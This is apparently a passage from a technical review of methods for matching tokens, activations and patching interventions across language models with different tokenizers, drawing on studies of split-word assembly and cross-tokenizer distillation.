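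| Ognev and colleagues | Four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters | 11,504 | 99.92% | Five Khmer phrases, a Hebrew word, a Lao name and two 17-digit numbers |

A text counts as a failure if the matching breaks down anywhere in it, so the share of lost tokens is smaller than the share of failed texts. Ognev and colleagues lost only 0.05 per cent of their tokens this way. But their corpus was English, and seven of the nine failures occurred in short passages in other scripts. The failure rate could be much higher for a corpus written in Khmer or Lao.

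These nine failures result from how the tokenizers split Khmer characters and long numbers. Some tokenizers split a Khmer character into single bytes, and an incomplete character decodes to a placeholder symbol that matches nothing in the other models. A run of characters split this way can also exceed the 16-token limit. The two long numbers exceeded it because Qwen3 and Gemma use one token for each digit.

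Matching at shared byte boundaries would avoid both problems, since it requires neither complete characters nor a limit, and the end of the text is always a shared boundary. However, the tokenizers must preserve the original bytes. If a tokenizer changes capitals or Unicode forms before splitting the text, the byte positions no longer agree, and matching the decoded text is easier. For English prompts with current open models, the two methods should nearly always give the same units.

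Skipping whitespace tokens does little harm in ordinary prose, where it removed 2 to 3 per cent of the tokens. In Python code, indentation determines which statements belong together, so a patching study of code should keep the whitespace tokens.

### Aligned chunks in distillation

Research on distillation between models with different tokenizers uses the same kind of unit, usually called an aligned chunk. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) defines chunks as aligned when their tokens decode to the same text in both models and so do all the tokens before them. The second condition prevents a match between two occurrences of the same word in different places.

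*CSD* (Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) finds chunks by character position. It starts a chunk where both models start a token, and extends whichever side ends earlier until the two sides end together. It then decodes both sides and rejects the chunk if the texts differ in more than whitespace or Unicode form. This check is worth adding to any alignment code, because an error in the recorded positions would otherwise go unnoticed.

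They also measured how often chunks contain more than one token on either side.

| Model pair | Chunks with more than one token on either side |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 | 1.83% |
| Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 | 2.95% |
| Qwen3 and Gemma 3 | 9.45% |
| Phi-4-mini and Gemma 3 | 10.25% |

Most positions therefore match one to one in running text, even between different families. But the positions that matter most in a patching study are often names, numbers and rare words, which tokenizers split more often than "the" or "and". A researcher should count the splits among the words that the experiment changes or patches, because splits could be common there even if the rate for the whole prompt is low.

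Researchers can also use chunks to compare probabilities at every point in a text. Scoring a chunk of the prompt in the same way as a whole answer shows how much probability each model assigned to the word.

The comparison is only approximate, because the place where a tokenizer ends a token is evidence about the next letters. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* reduces the error at the end of a chunk with Pimentel and Meister's word-ending correction. When the method moved Gemma 2 2B to Qwen 2's tokenizer, the correction raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 54.1 to 55.5. Most of the gain came from an instruction-following test, where the score rose from 46.7 to 58.0. The correction can evidently matter in practice, although this experiment tested it for training a model, not for reading one. Exact conversion to bytes would also remove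 the error at the start of the chunk, but it would take much more computation.

Yang and colleagues also compare alternatives to the observed text. If one model encodes "120" as a single token and the other as "1", "2", "0", the researchers hold "1" and "2" fixed and vary the last digit. This gives ten numbers, 120 to 129, that both models can score, plus a category for all the remaining probability. An interpretability study could use this to see which numbers compete with the correct one, but only among those that share its first two digits.

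Two models can face different tasks even at a correctly aligned position. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate teachers from several families. For one teacher, training on positions where the next token was pure whitespace reduced the share of programming problems the student solved from 49 to 9 per cent. Although the bytes matched, the student was learning how the teacher's tokenizer groups spaces, which is useless in its own vocabulary. Excluding those positions, about 3.5 per cent of the aligned positions in code, prevented the drop. In an interpretability study, a difference between two models at such positions could likewise reflect how each tokenizer groups spaces.

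### Which activation stands for a split word

Once the units match, model A has one activation for " Martin" at each layer and model B has two. Comparing activations requires one vector or number from each model, so the researcher has to choose one of model B's two activations or combine them.

Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at " Mar" can't depend on "tin". The activation at the last piece can depend on the whole word, so Ognev and colleagues, like Jiralerspong and Bricken, keep only that one. Jiralerspong and Bricken say they hope the final activation captures the meaning of the whole window.

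Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, offer the best evidence on this choice. They took English words that are single tokens in a model's vocabulary and split them into smaller tokens, such as " po" and "or" for " poor". They then compared activations near the end of the network at the last piece and at the whole-word token. A high cosine similarity means that the model has combined the pieces into a representation of the word.

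When the similarity is higher, the model's most likely next token is also more often the same as for the whole word. In Llama 2 7B, it was the same in 78 per cent of cases among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, and in 24 per cent among the fifth with the lowest.

Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to find where Llama 2 7B assembles the word. They paired a split that the model assembled well with one that it assembled badly, and copied single activations from the good run into the bad one. When the two splits had the same last piece, copying the attention output at that piece in the second layer closed 53 per cent of the gap in similarity. When they had the same first piece, copying the attention output had little effect, but copying the MLP output in the second layer also closed 53 per cent. Attention apparently carries a signal from the first piece to the last, where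 the MLP combines it with the last piece.

They found the same pattern in twelve models from eight families. Even for words of up to six pieces, the model assembled the word at the last piece, and the pieces in between passed the signal along. This took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which most recent families use, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position. In every model, the process was concentrated in the first 6 to 30 per cent of the layers.

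The last piece can therefore reasonably represent the whole word from about a third of the way through the network. Before that, the comparison is partly between " Martin" and the fragment "tin", and the two activations may differ only because model B hasn't finished combining the pieces of the name. Both feature-learning studies used layers past this point, with Jiralerspong and Bricken using layers near the middle and Ognev and colleagues using layers at about 85 per cent of the depth.

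A model can also fail to assemble a word from its pieces. Llama 2 handled " ad" plus "vanced" almost exactly like "advanced", but after " advance" plus "d" it predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word. The similarity was 0.94 for "folder" assembled from " fo" and "lder", but only 0.51 for "food" assembled from " fo" and "od".

These failures probably overstate the problem for natural text. Llama's tokenizer would never split those words, so the model had little training on the pieces, whereas model B was trained on " Mar" plus "tin" every time the name occurred. Busigin and Pinter couldn't test naturally split words, because these have no single-token version to compare the last piece with. They trained a simple classifier to predict from early-layer activations whether assembly will succeed. It ranked a successful split above a failed one 94 per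 cent of the time for isolated words and 97 per cent in natural text. A similar classifier might flag words whose last piece is a poor stand-in for the whole word, if it also works on naturally split words.

High agreement between models is weak evidence that using the last piece of a split word works. In Ognev and colleagues' data, a typical shared feature's activations had a correlation of 0.79 between models, but 93 per cent of the matched units were single tokens in all four models. Split words could therefore have had a much lower correlation with little effect on that figure. Computing the correlation separately for split words would show whether they did.

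### Averaging over the pieces

Dravid and colleagues average the activations of all the tokens in a unit. They were looking for Rosetta Neurons, their name for MLP neurons in different models whose activations rise and fall together on the same text. A neuron can fire on any piece of a word, so keeping only the last piece would lose some of the signal.

Suppose one neuron fires when a name is complete and another fires on the letters "Mar". Both have an activation of 8 at " Martin" in model A. The table shows their counterparts in model B.

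| Neuron fires on | Model A | " Mar" in B | "tin" in B | Last piece in B | Mean in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete name | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| The letters "Mar" | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Reading only the last piece gives the right value for the first neuron but misses the second completely. Taking the mean detects both but halves their values, and in a word of four pieces it would leave only a quarter. The mean therefore suits a search for neurons that could respond to anything, while the last piece suits questions about the meaning of a word. The mean is a poor choice for comparing the strength of responses, because a tokenizer that splits more words would make the same neuron look weaker.

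Dravid and colleagues ran each comparison on about 10 million tokens, and averaging probably affected few of the units. They also tested whether alignment matters by shuffling the positions in one of the models. The number of matching neurons fell to between about 20 and 100 per model pair and no longer grew steadily with model size. This shows that the matches depend on the models processing the same text, but shuffling is too drastic a test to show whether averaging is better than taking the last piece.

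### Patching and blocking the whole word

An experiment that intervenes on a word should intervene on all of its pieces. Suppose the clean prompt mentions Martin and the corrupted one mentions Peter, and model B splits them into " Mar" plus "tin" and " Pet" plus "er". If the experimenter patches only the first position in an early layer, the run contains " Mar" followed by "er", a name that neither prompt mentions. If they patch only the second, it contains " Pet" followed by "tin". In model A, patching the same word replaces the whole name.

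Patching only the last piece may be enough in later layers, when it represents the full name. But attention heads in those layers can still read directly from earlier pieces such as " Mar". To check whether the last piece is enough, the experimenter can compare patching it alone with patching all the pieces, and find the layer from which the results agree.

A word's pieces need to be patched together because adding up the effects of separate patches can understate the word's importance. If either piece alone is enough for the model to identify a name, corrupting one at a time has no effect, so the sum is zero even though the name is essential and corrupting both pieces removes it.

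The same applies to attention blocking, which stops one position from reading another by setting the attention weight between them to zero. To test whether the last prompt position reads the name directly, the experimenter has to block its attention to both " Mar" and "tin" in the same layers. If the experimenter blocks only "tin", the last position can still read " Mar", which is enough to identify Martin when no other name in the prompt starts that way.

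If the experimenter blocks attention to the name, the block should apply only to positions after the name. Model B assembles the word through attention from "tin" to " Mar". Blocking that attention would test whether model B can read the name at all, and model A has no corresponding step to block.

### A control of the same size

Intervening on the whole word changes two positions in model B but only one in model A, and a larger intervention can have a larger effect for reasons unrelated to the name. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* reports a result with the same ambiguity, in which patching a larger image region raised recovery in Qwen. Recovery may have risen because the added image tokens contained part of the bar, or because the patch replaced more of the image.

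A suitable control applies the same intervention to an unrelated word in the same prompt. The best choice is a word that, like the name, is one token in model A and two in model B, and that is about as far from the end of the prompt. In this invented example, the experimenter blocks attention to each word and measures how far the whole-answer margin falls.

| Blocked word | Fall in model A | Fall in model B |
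|---|---|---|
| " Martin" | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Unrelated word with the same token counts | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Without the control, the name would seem to matter 40 per cent more in model B, but the two models look the same once the control's effect is subtracted. Any single control word may happen to matter, so it is better to average over several. Subtracting also assumes that the two effects are additive, which is only roughly true, so a study should report both rows as well as the difference.

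Busigin and Pinter used such a control to check that the second layer's attention was assembling words and not just carrying information between neighbouring tokens. They made the same patch in ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", where it closed 6.2 per cent of the gap, compared with 50.8 per cent for split words on the same measure. Both conditions had two tokens and one patched position, so the size of the intervention can't explain the difference.

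For patching, the size of the change in each activation also matters. A random-vector control like Thavarasa and Sukumar's can account for this if the random vector added at each position has the same norm as the change the real patch makes there.

### Clean and corrupted prompts of different lengths

Replacing one name with another can change the length of the prompt in one model but not in the other. With the original tokenizer B, Martin takes two tokens and Peter takes one, so every position after the name shifts by one between the clean and corrupted runs of model B, while nothing shifts in model A. In model B, code that patches by position number would copy the activation of the wrong word throughout the rest of the prompt.

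The two prompts are identical except for the name, which solves most of the matching problem. The experimenter can match the text after the name by counting bytes from the end of the prompt. The text before the name needs no patching because tokens can't attend to later ones, so the activations there are the same in both runs.

In models such as GPT-2, which add a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, patching an activation into a different position also copies the vector for its original position. Rotary encoding uses position only inside the attention calculation, so copying the residual stream is safer. Attention weights are harder to copy in any model because a longer prompt has more of them at each position.

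The name itself remains a problem. If the clean name has two pieces and the corrupted name has one, the activation of " Mar" has no matching position in the corrupted run. The experimenter can patch only the last piece, in layers where it already represents the whole name, but this omits whatever later positions read directly from " Mar". When patching from the one-piece name into the two-piece name, they can patch the last piece and block later positions from attending to the extra one.

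It is simpler to choose pairs of names that each model splits into the same number of tokens, even if that number differs between models. Martin and Maria qualify because both are one token in model A and two in model B. This condition is much weaker than requiring single tokens everywhere. Three of the six possible pairs among the four names meet it, while the single-token filter left none. An experiment can use this rule for the names it patches in the prompt even if it uses a stricter one for its answers.

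Patching results can be misleading when two names start with the same token. Martin and Maria both begin with " Mar" in model B, so the activations at that position are identical in the two runs, and patching it alone has no effect at any layer. A grid of single tokens would make it seem that model B doesn't use the first half of the name. Using shared units avoids this because it merges that column into the one for the whole name.

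Adding noise to the name's embeddings keeps the number of tokens constant without requiring a second name. Zhang and Nanda compared this corruption with replacing the subject. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about which positions matter, so a comparison should use the same kind of corruption in every model.

### Tokens that cover several words

A unit can also be longer than a word. A SuperBPE tokenizer may have " by the way" as one token, while another tokenizer has " by", " the" and " way", which end at bytes 3, 7 and 11. The only shared boundary is at byte 11. The SuperBPE model has no separate activation for " the", so no patch can test that word alone, and the grid needs one column for the whole phrase.

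Ordinary tokenizers have smaller versions of this problem. Yang and colleagues list tokens that are in one model's vocabulary but not the other's. In Python programs, the most frequent of these include a space joined to a line break, and a closing bracket joined to a colon and a line break. In arithmetic problems, they include "/day" and "/week". A token in code or mathematics may therefore combine a symbol with the word or line break next to it.

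Two tokenizers can also split a phrase into tokens that partly overlap. If one divides "abc" into "ab" and "c" and the other into "a" and "bc", both produce two tokens, but the only boundary they share is at the end. Pairing the tokens in order would match "ab" with "a". In the four pairs that Yang and colleagues examined, chunks with several tokens on both sides made up at most 1.58 per cent of the total.

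Long units do little harm in parts of the prompt that the experiment doesn't examine. If a long unit combines a word under study with its neighbours, the experimenter can often reword the prompt so that the word stands alone in every model. If not, they should drop the prompt for all the models.
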